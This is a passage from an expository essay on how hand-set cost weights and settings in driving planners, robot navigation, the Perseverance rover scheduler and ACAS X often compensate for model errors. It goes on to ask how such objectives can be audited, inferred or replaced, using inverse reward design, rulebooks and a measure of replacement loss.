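Other parts of the design make sense only in light of how the planner searches. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the grid search almost never finds the best path, so a second program smooths the result. The second program's cost function has no obstacle term. Instead, $g(s)$ now stands for the rough path from the grid search, and a new weight, $w_4$, penalises departures from it. Staying close to the rough path doesn't matter to passengers in itself, but that path already keeps a suitable distance from obstacles. The weight therefore partly expresses how far to trust the first search, and a different value might work better if engineers made the grid finer.

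The path cost also leaves out fast traffic unless it is oncoming, because the designers wanted the car to deal with fast vehicles by changing lanes instead of edging around them. The speed step does take fast traffic into account, so someone who read only the path cost could wrongly conclude that the designers didn't mind hitting fast cars.

### What Apollo's numbers mean

Apollo also includes an alternative called the Lattice Planner. *Lattice Planner规划算法权重*, a developer's post that reproduces part of the code, gives its default weights.

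| Term in the cost function | Weight |
|---|---|
| Travel along the road | 10 |
| Sideways comfort | 10 |
| Collision along the road | 5 |
| Distance from the lane's centre line | 2 |
| Sideways force in bends | 1.5 |
| Jerk along the road | 1 |

The weight on comfort is twice the weight on collisions, but each weight multiplies a term with its own units and typical size, so we can't tell from the weights alone how the planner will trade one term against another.

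The obstacle weight in Apollo's speed search is misleading on its own. *Planning-Apollo速度决策规划*, a developer's annotated copy of the code, gives its default value as 1. The code multiplies this weight by ten billion, and then by the square of the shortfall in metres when the gap to the obstacle ahead is less than 20 metres. A gap of 19 metres therefore adds ten billion to the cost, and a gap of 10 metres adds a trillion. Drivers in slow traffic often leave less than 20 metres, so these figures would be absurd as a statement of what anyone wants. They make more sense as a way to write a following-distance rule into a cost function, much like the infinite costs in ACAS X.

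### Learning a cost from human drivers

Baidu's engineers originally tuned their cost functions by hand. According to *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018), engineers usually begin with simple situations and move on to complicated ones. When the car drives badly in a new situation, they adjust the weights or add parameters. Evaluating one set of parameters can take thousands of driving scenarios, and terms that overlap in meaning can make the tuned planner unstable.

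They therefore developed a program that learns the cost function (which they write as a reward, with the sign reversed) from recordings of human drivers. For each recorded moment, the program generates random alternatives to what the driver did next, then adjusts the function so that the driver's trajectory scores better than the alternatives. An alternative that scores better than the driver's trajectory counts twenty times as heavily as one that scores worse by the same margin. The program compares trajectories only within the same moment, since ordinary driving looks very different on a motorway than in heavy traffic.

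The team trained the function on more than 1,000 hours of driving and 2.8 billion random trajectories. A small neural network combines 21 features of the car's situation, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. The function does this for 18 moments over the next eight seconds and adds up the results, with a learned weight for each moment. A few hundred learned numbers have replaced a short list of weights, so a reader can't look at one number to see how much jerk matters.

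In more than 3,400 simulated cases, the tuned planner had no collisions and kept its forward jerk within the limit 97.8% of the time. Another learning method, which pooled all situations, also had no collisions but stayed within the jerk limit 71.2% of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether either method improved on hand tuning. By July 2018, cars with the tuned function had driven more than 25,000 miles on roads.

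Baidu's program looks for a cost that explains what people did, whereas the weights that Jain and colleagues found for their simulated car were chosen to make up for the planner's weaknesses. In effect, Baidu's program finds an as-if cost for human drivers, which engineers then install as a car's coded cost. This makes the cost closer to a separate input, and Fan and colleagues say that engineers can use it with a different search method.

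But the as-if cost of a human driver may depend on that driver's skill. Someone who can see brake lights three cars ahead can safely follow at a distance that would be too short for a planner that tracks only the nearest car. A cost learned from this driver would put too low a penalty on the short gap, and engineers would have to raise it to suit the planner's poorer predictions. The learned cost may also depend on the random alternatives, which come from the same trajectory generator that the car uses on the road. And because the final decision rests on simulations and road tests of the whole planner, engineers may still adjust the learned cost.

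### Uber's one-second delay

Engineers can also make up for another module's errors with a setting that isn't a cost weight. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat.

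Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation that the system recognised a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it did not brake. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to stop false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The feature held back any planned braking for one second while the system alerted the operator and handed over control. That left 0.2 seconds, and the operator began braking only after the impact. Braking immediately could still have reduced the force of the collision.

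The delay was a timing rule and not part of a cost function, but it served the same purpose as the delivery robot's weight of 18. In both cases, engineers changed how the planner acted to make up for errors elsewhere, which for the delay were errors in perception.

The right delay depends on those errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unnecessary emergency stop has a cost of 1, and waiting a second in a real emergency has a cost of 1,000. If the perception system raises 2,000 false alarms for every real emergency, and all of them clear within a second, a one-second delay avoids a cost of 2,000 but adds 1,000. If engineers improve perception so that there are only 100 false alarms for every real emergency, the delay avoids a cost of 100 but still adds 1,000. The engineers should then remove the delay, even though they care about smooth rides and safety as much as before.

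The right setting also depends on whether the car has an alert operator ready to brake. A one-second delay does less harm if it does, so a delay that seemed tolerable with an operator could be indefensible without one.

Uber could have dealt with false alarms in the model instead. The planner could estimate the probability that an obstacle is real, multiply it by the cost of a collision, and brake when the result exceeds the cost of an emergency stop. It would then delay braking only when a detection was doubtful. If the estimated probabilities were accurate, better perception would shorten the delay without anyone changing a setting.

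### Driving planners in 2025 and 2026

Open-source driving software still has many settings that people adjust by hand. In Autoware 2.0.0, a widely known example, users can choose between methods of smoothing the car's speed. The lane-change module has its own parameter file, which includes a setting for whether the collision check considers all the predicted paths of other vehicles. An engineer who wanted more cautious lane changes could probably get them either by changing this setting, which isn't a cost weight, or by penalising lane changes more heavily.

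Some companies now train neural networks to produce the car's trajectory directly. Such a network may not minimise a coded cost function while the car is driving. People still decide what the training rewards, and they may add a conventional planner or a set of rules to check the network's trajectories, so the training objective or the check could still contain hand-set weights.

It is hard to say how common such cost functions are in commercial cars, since most companies keep theirs secret. Even Apollo's public defaults may differ from the settings in Baidu's own vehicles. Researchers do publish reward functions for driving, some of which Knox and colleagues have examined, but a function written for a research paper may not resemble one in a product. The evidence from Apollo and Uber shows that engineers have built planners this way, but not how many companies still do.

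### Navigation software for robots

Settings for robots are easier to find. Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is open-source software with a navigation package. One part of the package plans a route across the map. Another, the local planner, simulates driving for a short time at various speeds and turning rates, then picks the simulated drive with the lowest cost. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017) gives that cost as

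$$w_p\, d_{\text{path}} + w_g\, d_{\text{goal}} + w_o\, c_{\max}$$

Here $d_{\text{path}}$ is the distance in metres from the end of the simulated drive to the planned route, $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance in metres from the same point to a nearby goal, and $c_{\max}$ is the highest obstacle cost along the drive, on a scale from 0 to 254. The guide sets the three weights to 32, 20 and 0.02 for the SCITOS G5 robot and reports that these values work well in simulation.

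With these weights, the worst possible obstacle cost adds only 0.02 × 254 = 5.08, about the same as ending up 16 centimetres from the route. The robot doesn't depend on this weight alone to avoid crashes, because a separate setting rules out drives that would leave it too little time to stop. Raising the obstacle weight to make the robot more careful can cause other problems. According to the guide, a high value makes the robot indecisive, and it gets stuck in place.

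This may be because the formula measures both distances at the end of the simulated drive, so they act as terminal costs, and their influence depends on how far ahead the robot simulates. Suppose the robot can drive towards the goal at half a metre per second. In a two-second simulation, driving gets it 1 metre closer than standing still, which lowers its cost by 20. Now suppose the way forward passes an obstacle with a cost of 250, while standing still has an obstacle cost of 0. If the engineers have raised the obstacle weight to 0.1, driving on adds 25, which is more than the 20 it saves, so the robot stays where it is.

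If the engineers lengthen the simulation to four seconds, the robot gets 2 metres closer to its goal, which lowers its cost by 40. The obstacle still adds only 25, because the formula counts the highest obstacle cost, not the total. So the robot drives past the obstacle. The engineers have made it take more risk by changing a search setting, without changing any cost weights.

Tuning tools and manuals list cost weights alongside settings for search and simulation. *CURE* (2024), a work on automatic tuning in robotics, lists the weights on path and goal distance in the same table as the simulation length and the number of speeds to sample. Nav2's *Smac State Lattice Planner*, part of the documentation for a newer ROS navigation package, gives default weights of 0.3 for smoothing a path and 0.2 for keeping it close to the original, alongside limits on the number of search steps and the planning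 time.

Settings that suit one robot may also fail on another. In *An implementation of ROS Autonomous Navigation on Parallax Eddie platform* (2021), the default parameters made a robot drive erratically and miss its stopping point. Its developers watched it move and chose new parameters that best balanced good navigation against the amount of computation required. Like any user of the navigation package, they wanted the robot to drive to a place and stop there, but their hardware needed different parameter values.

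### The Perseverance rover's priorities

Every activity in the daily plan of NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been on Mars since 2021, has a *priority*. The scheduler uses this number to decide which activity, such as a drive or a photograph, to place first. The number doesn't rank activities by scientific value, although its name sounds like a statement of what people want.

The onboard scheduler has been part of normal operations since October 2023. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that in about a year it handled more than 7,000 activities people had requested and added nearly 800 metres of driving. It runs on a 133 MHz processor that it shares with about 90 other tasks. To save computation, it takes the activities in order of priority, finds a time for each, and never goes back to move one. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) explains that this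 keeps the estimated time for each run below 30 seconds.

Suppose the scientists care most about a two-hour drilling job, which can start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00. They care less about a two-hour observation that must start at 10:00, and the rover can't do both at once. If drilling has the higher priority, the scheduler may place it at 10:00, leaving no time for the observation. The rover can do both if the observation has the higher priority, because the scheduler then places drilling at 12:00. The less valuable activity therefore needs the higher priority. A scheduler that could go back and move the drilling would not need the priorities reversed in this way.

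*Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness* (Chi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) presents a program developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) to find good priorities. The program starts by favouring activities with the earliest start deadlines. It then simulates the day ten times, randomly varying how long activities take, and raises the priority of any activity that failed to run. It repeats this until everything fits or time runs out. An activity must have a higher priority than any activity that depends on it, even if it has little value in itself.

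The program can also change an activity's "preferred" start time. If one activity fails to run, the program may move the preferred times of others to make room for it, and those times may then no longer reflect anyone's preference.

In simulations based on plans with 20 to 40 activities, this method completed more activities than random priorities, priorities based on deadlines, or priorities based on the order in which activities started in a human expert's schedule. Chi and colleagues judged the results by how many activities ran and, with much less weight, by how much energy remained in the battery. As in the pendulum experiments, the human-readable objective was in the tuning program. That objective treated every activity as mandatory, so it ignored differences in scientific value.

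It is less clear how operators choose priorities now. Before the landing, *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal et al., 2020) reported that priorities came from this kind of repeated adjustment. But in April 2022, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien et al., 2022) still described the simulation method as a prototype and said the mission was considering other tools. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich et al., 2025) reports that when the onboard scheduler first took over, the ground software also added constraints that fixed the order of activities. These constraints probably reduced the effect of the priorities on the schedule.

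Daily operations provide better evidence about another label, "optional". Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that the power model used on Earth is too cautious, since it allows for a lot of idle time the rover doesn't need. Optional activities don't count against this model, so operators can fit more into a plan by marking activities as optional. The rover often carries them out even when the model predicts too little energy. An activity may therefore be marked optional to get around a model error, though an outsider could easily take the label to mean that the scientists care less about it.

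The operators sometimes even add an activity that nobody wants for its own sake. Hazelrig and colleagues show a plan with a "synthetic" activity that makes the rover wake up and start heating earlier. It acts as a "shock absorber" for a real activity that might otherwise miss its permitted time if warming up took longer than expected. With more accurate predictions of heating, the operators could delete the synthetic activity and lose no science.

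## Whether an explicit objective can be audited by reading it

Someone who read the Perseverance rover's daily plan could easily misjudge what its scientists care about, because operators choose some priorities and labels to suit the software. But careful readers of a cost function can find serious mistakes in it, often without running the planner.

### What a careful reader can find

Reading an objective can reveal some faults. If a car's cost function has no term for passenger comfort, nothing in it discourages hard braking. If the delivery robot's crowding term has a minus sign where it needs a plus, the robot will seek people out. A reader can also see hard limits, such as the infinite costs that stop ACAS X from issuing advisories near the ground. Finally, a reader can calculate how much of one thing the planner will accept in return for another, and ask whether anybody would agree to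 that trade.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) set out eight checks for this kind of reading. They surveyed 19 publications on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning and examined ten in detail. An auditor can do about half of the checks with only the reward function.

| Check | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the function prefer a trip that people agree is worse? | The function |
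| Does it accept more risk than people would? | The function |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | The function |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | The function |
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result? | The function, and the purpose of each term |
| Has the trained system found a loophole? | The system's behaviour |
| Did the designers tune the function by watching the system? | The history of the design |
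| Is the description of the task complete? | The full specification, including time steps and stopping rules |

For the first check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked.

The second check uses the same two outcomes and adds a completed trip. Let $G$ be the total reward for an outcome, and let $p$ be the chance of completing the trip at which the function scores driving and staying parked equally:

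$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{completed}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a function gives 10 points per kilometre, the trip is 10 kilometres long, and a parked car scores 0. With a crash penalty of 40, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 40 = 10 points, which is more than it would score by staying parked. With a penalty of 250, the same crash scores −200, so a car that completes two trips for every crash, or crashes once every 25 kilometres, scores the same as a parked one. Raising that break-even point to 100,000 kilometres per crash would take a penalty of 1,000,000 points. A reader who judged the penalties by appearance would probably object to that one before the 250, because it looks absurd beside 10 points per kilometre.

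Knox and colleagues compared the nine functions with estimates of how often people crash. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be rated acceptable. Real-world standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from work on a racing video game.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping would have avoided this kind of harm. But eight publications in the detailed group clearly shaped their rewards, and none of them explicitly separated the guidance from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that the guidance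 was harmless.

### Why designers write such functions

The designers of eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues that they had written their functions as weighted sums, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues object that such tuning changes the problem to suit one way of solving it. The resulting function may also fail in situations the designers never tried, or with a car that trains for longer.

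A designer could defend a low crash penalty by pointing out that an untrained car crashes constantly, so under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a better driver, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The second suggestion implies that the best penalty for training depends on how well the car drives. They argue that designers should write down the true value separately, so that a reader can find it.

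They accept trial and error when designers tune guidance that they have labelled as guidance, or when designers revise the reward because watching the system has changed their minds about what they want. The ACAS X team did the second when it began to penalise disruptive advisories.

All of these were learning systems, which no longer use the reward once trained. Knox and colleagues consider designing a reward equivalent to designing a planner's cost function, and the checks use the same arithmetic for both. But the survey doesn't show how common such faults are in planners' cost functions.

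Researchers have since tried to measure reward functions' agreement with human preferences directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's, with the warning that the score is only as good as the preferences the person gives. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) covers both tuning rewards by hand and learning them. Language models now write some reward functions too, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several such methods.

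Checks like these assume that the cost function is meant to express what people want. With a weight of 18, the delivery robot fails the first check because its cost function ranks the long way round the coffee queue above the shortcut that the university prefers. With a weight of 6, it passes but crowds people in the courtyard. An auditor would also have flagged the lowered collision penalty that made Jain and colleagues' simulated car drive better. Even a sign that looks wrong can be deliberate. In Gros and Zanon's example, the right correction for a bad model put a negative weight on distance from the target. A tuned cost function that fails a check needs an explanation, but it may not be faulty.

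### One behaviour, many explanations

Watching the system as well as reading its cost function may not settle such cases, because different designs can produce the same behaviour. For example, each of the following designs would make the delivery robot avoid the courtyard and take the long way round the coffee queue.

| Cost of one second near a person | Rest of the planner |
|---|---|
| 18 | Predicts a third of the real crowding in the courtyard |
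| 18 | Predicts crowding correctly everywhere |
| 6 | Correct in the courtyard, predicts three times too much at the queue |
| 0 | Ignores the cost and follows a fixed list of routes |

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the policy, like the one in the last row of the table. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help identify its reward, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

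Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour makes it harder to identify what the agent wants. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several silly pairs come close to that minimum. One combines a reward that is always zero with a planner that ignores it. Another combines a planner that looks no further than the next action with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. A sensible account of a person has to describe what the person wants and also how they forget, misjudge and miscalculate, which takes far more description. To reach that account, an observer has to add assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and behaviour alone can't supply them.

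Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what people want. An auditor of a planner has one advantage over someone doing that, because the auditor can open the program, read the 18, and rule out the last two rows. The auditor can also compare the robot's predictions with its logs and find that it predicted 4 seconds of crowding in the courtyard when the real figure was 12. That rules out the second row and leaves one design.

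But the auditor still doesn't know what the university wants. Perhaps somebody there decided that a second near a person is worth 18 seconds of delay, and nobody has noticed that the model is wrong. The robot then behaves in the courtyard as if the figure were 6, and the engineers should repair the model and keep the weight at 18. Or perhaps the university wants 6 and the engineers tripled it to make up for the model's error, in which case they should repair the model and lower the weight. The program, its predictions and its behaviour are identical in both cases, so the auditor can't tell which repair is right without knowing why the weight is 18, and the reason isn't in the code unless somebody wrote it there.

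### Checking ACAS X without reading its costs

Another way to audit a planner is to check its decisions against an independent standard, without relying on its cost function. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this for run 13, a version of ACAS X, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, working closely with the system's developers.

They first worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, a set of positions for the other aircraft from which no near mid-air collision can happen if the pilot complies. They assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot starts to follow the advisory within a given time and with at least a given acceleration. Under these assumptions, they proved the regions safe with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete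 decisions. The proofs don't use the planner's costs or its table, so engineers can reuse the safe regions each time they retune the planner.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with what ACAS X advises. ACAS X stores its scores in two linked tables, the larger of which has about 38 million points. Together the tables define 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and current advisories. The researchers called a combination a counterexample if the table's advisory was not provably safe but another available advisory was. They reported about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the combinations, assuming that pilots take three seconds to respond, and 2.4% assuming an immediate response.

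The other 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate. The comparison also counted every combination equally, however rarely aircraft meet in that way, so 2.3% is not the chance that ACAS X will give bad advice on a real flight. The denominator is also uncertain. In a longer 2017 article, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report similar counts but say that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion combinations in which no advisory was already on display, which would make 15 billion about 8% of the total.

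Many of the counterexamples were harmless. The first comparison assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed one follow-up advisory, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14% of all combinations), depending on how quickly pilots responded and how hard they manoeuvred. The remaining counterexamples are more worrying because a later correction might come too late.

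One counterexample from the first comparison involved two aircraft approaching head-on, one climbing and the other descending towards it. They would have passed safely if both had carried on. The table's advice to the climbing aircraft was not to climb, and a pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off and had a near collision about 20 seconds later, unless the system changed its advice. Jeannin and colleagues traced the case mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. Nobody could have found this problem by reading the costs, which already penalised near collisions heavily.

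In an earlier comparison using run 12, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked about 4.5 million head-on situations and found 32,782 in which a different advisory would have been provably safe. The developers had already found some of the same problems in their own simulations. This is some reassurance that simulation can find such problems, though the exhaustive check covered situations that a simulation might never sample.

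The method assumed that both aircraft's positions and speeds were known perfectly and that the other aircraft had no collision avoidance system. It left out the online costs that ACAS X adds during flight. It also checked only the points stored in the table, although the system usually has to interpolate between them. The 2017 article therefore calls the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later proved safe regions for encounters in which the other aircraft also manoeuvres. They consider it infeasible to verify the ACAS X implementation directly.

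The auditors also needed to know something about the objective to interpret their findings. The designers of ACAS X wanted to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, so they accepted some advisories that the geometric standard rejects. An auditor who knew only the safe regions couldn't tell whether one of these advisories was a deliberate compromise or a mistake.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of using the safe regions to improve the system. The developers could add a prohibitive cost for unsafe advisories when they compute the table, add a similar cost during flight, or install a separate component that replaces an unsafe advisory with a safe one. Adding a cost would make the cost function harder to read as a statement of what people want, because the right size for the new cost would depend on the other costs. The separate component would leave the costs unchanged, and its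 rule would be easy to state.

### Treating the written cost as evidence

Some researchers accept that a coded cost may not mean what it appears to, and try to infer what its designers intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence of what they want in others.

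They assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they like in the setting where they test it. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designers wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what they really want, and $\tilde M$ the test setting. For a trajectory $\xi$, let $\phi(\xi)$ list the quantities that matter, such as seconds of travel and seconds near people. Then

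$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi$ describes the trajectories that the system produces with the written weights, and $\beta$ is higher for more skilful designers. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible $w$ being the true one:

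$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of $\phi(\xi)$ under the written weights, $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the exponential term over all the weights the designers might have written.

Suppose the engineers set the delivery robot's weight to 18 after testing it only in the courtyard, where it took the service road. We start by treating three possible true weights, 2, 6 and 18, as equally likely. Of the weights the engineers might have entered, half would have sent the robot down the service road and half the other way, and $\beta$ is 0.1 per second of cost. What we infer about the true weight depends on whether we use the 12 seconds of crowding that actually occur in the courtyard or the 4 seconds that the robot's model predicts.

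| True weight | Probability, using real crowding | Probability, using predicted crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 43% | 3% |
| 18 | 56% | 96% |

With the real figures, the 18 is only weak evidence of the intended weight. The method all but rules out 2 but can't distinguish 6 from 18, which fairly reflects what the courtyard test established. With the predicted figures, the method implies that the engineers almost certainly meant 18, because in the robot's mistaken model the service road is worth taking only if the weight is above 15. Inverse reward design can therefore uncover a weight that makes up for a wrong model, but only if the person using it knows how the model was wrong.

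Evidence from a second setting helps identify the true weight. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) asks people to design a separate reward for each environment, then infers a distribution over the true reward from all of them. No single coded weight makes the robot behave well in both places, because the courtyard needs a weight above 15 and the coffee queue needs one below about 13. But if the engineers could enter a different weight for each, the resulting behaviour would suggest a true weight between 5 and 13, a range that includes the university's 6.

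Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed a different problem, that designers forget things. They tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's test maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer rewarded the robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then faced maps that were 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot could not tell how the designer would value lava, so it planned for the worst plausible value and entered lava less often.

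Inverse reward design also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched began to differ, and when the designer had never given the robot a way to recognise lava. Both the literal robot and the one using inverse reward design did worse if they first sorted the terrain into known types. The literal robot could then mistake lava for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it reasoned about depended on the sorted types instead of the raw observations.

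Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst will also avoid a pot of gold its designer forgot to mention, and they suggest that the robot ask its designer in such cases. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each set of weights it considers, which would be slow for a large system. The experiments covered only rewards that are weighted sums. In an audit, the method would probably be most useful for listing the objectives consistent with a written cost function and the tests behind it, so that an auditor can ask the designers which one they meant.

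### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

Another remedy is to write the objective in a form that people can read. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach that nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. A *rule* is a function that measures how badly a trajectory breaks a requirement, for example by counting the seconds spent above the speed limit. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

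Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, the car crosses. A reader of Apollo's weights has to know the units and typical size of each term, but a reader of this ranking doesn't, because it uses no weights. Designers can also leave two rules unranked if they don't mind which one the car breaks.

An experiment on nuTonomy's research platform shows that people can learn a planner's priorities by reading its ranked rules. In the planner's input, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, too close for the car to stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, measured by speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. With an added, higher-ranked rule against collisions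 that would be the car's fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. Anyone who reads the second set of rules can see that it ranks legal fault above the speed of the crash, and can object. Censi and colleagues think that regulators should settle the most important rankings after public debate.

A strict ranking is clear, but it can't express a moderate preference, such as that one second near a person is as bad as six seconds of delay. If the university ranks crowding above delay, the robot will drive for an extra hour to spare someone a second of crowding, and if the university ranks delay first, the robot will push through any crowd to save a second.

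Rulebooks still contain numbers. Designers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and in one of the experiments the weight in such a sum changed the path a car took when changing lanes near a junction. Rules also have thresholds, such as the clearance a car should keep from an obstacle. Censi and colleagues recommend learning these thresholds from data to match local driving habits. But an engineer could widen the clearance to allow for a poor sensor, and a reader who saw "1.5 metres" would not know how much was for the sensor. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same kind of rulebook, with rules such as maintaining clearance from pedestrians at all times, so the same question applies to its clearances.

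The length of the list also makes it harder to audit. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered the order of these groups open to discussion, except for human safety at the top. The planner also applies the rules to predicted trajectories, so a wrong prediction can lead to a collision even if the rule against collisions has the highest priority.

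### What a useful audit would need

An auditor of the delivery robot could work from a short record like this one.

| Item | Entry for the crowding term |
|---|---|
| Cost | 18 per second near a person |
| Reason | The university's figure is 6; engineers tripled it because the model predicts a third of the real crowding in the courtyard |
| Model and search | Model assumes that walkers keep walking; search compares the courtyard with the service road |
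| Behavioural tests | Courtyard: takes the service road, as intended. Coffee queue: takes the long way round, which the university does not want |

The first row alone would mislead a reader. The second gives the number the university can debate, and the third shows when the 18 will stop being right. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that reward design assumes the modelled environment matches the real one. An engineer who repairs the robot's model can see from the record that the weight has to change too, whereas the engineers who inherited TCAS's hand-tuned rules had no such record.

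Stated reasons can be wrong, so an auditor should test them where possible. If the weight of 18 compensates for errors in the model, then retuning the robot in a simulation that behaves exactly as the model predicts should return the weight to about 6. If the best weight stayed near 18, the engineers would have to look for another explanation, such as a limit in the search or a preference that nobody wrote down. Gros and Zanon ran a check of this kind on their simulated evaporator.

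The choice of behavioural tests matters as much as their number, and it is hard to guess which situations will expose a fault. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes new environments to a reward designer. In experiments with simulated designers, it led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. Some of the most useful environments had looked easy. In one, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars.

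## Whether an explicit objective can be replaced with the rest left alone

Even with a record of why the delivery robot's crowding weight is 18, an engineer may not know what to enter when the university changes its priorities. Suppose the university wants a more careful robot and decides that a second near a person is as bad as 10 seconds of delay, instead of 6. If the engineer replaces the 18 with 10, the robot becomes less careful. In the courtyard, it predicts 4 seconds of crowding and computes 100 + 10 × 4 = 140, which is less than the 160 for the service road, so it drives through the crowd.

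### Measuring the loss

Let $J'(c)$ be the average cost, by the new task objective, of what the system actually does with coded cost $c$. Then

$$\text{replacement loss} = J'(c_{\text{dropped in}}) - J'(c_{\text{retuned}})$$

The first term is for the planner with the new objective written directly into it, and the second is for the planner after engineers have retuned it for that objective. For the robot, we can add up each trip separately, counting only the 40-second detour for the trip past the courtyard and only the crowding for the trip past the coffee queue.

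| Planner | Courtyard | Coffee queue | Total by the new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 dropped in | 220 | 30 | 250 |
| Retuned (any weight above 15) | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct model, weight of 10 | 160 | 30 | 190 |

The replacement loss is 50. The last 10 seconds result from the wrong model, and no single weight can remove them. Retuning would leave the old 18 in place, although the university's figure has risen by two thirds.

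The measurement needs a written task objective, a way to run the system many times, and test situations the engineers did not use for retuning. It also needs more than one new objective, because a planner may pass by luck. If the university had chosen 30, the robot would have taken the right route in both places.

The loss also depends on what the engineers may adjust. When the robot's candidate generator left out the service road, a weight of 30 sent the robot past the lake at a cost of 390, and no other weight would have done better. A comparison limited to cost weights would therefore show no loss. If the engineers may also change the generator, the loss is 390 − 160 = 230.

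A different experiment keeps the task objective and changes the model, the solver or the surroundings. We then compare the old weights with retuned ones in the new system and call the difference the *upgrade loss*. In the scalar example, correcting the model without changing the weight gave an upgrade loss of about 0.007. Both losses are signs of entanglement, but a planner can have one without the other. For example, a robot with a correct model and a narrow candidate generator might benefit from any sensor improvement but still fail under a new objective. Most published experiments measure something closer to the upgrade loss.

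### Collision avoidance on parallel runways

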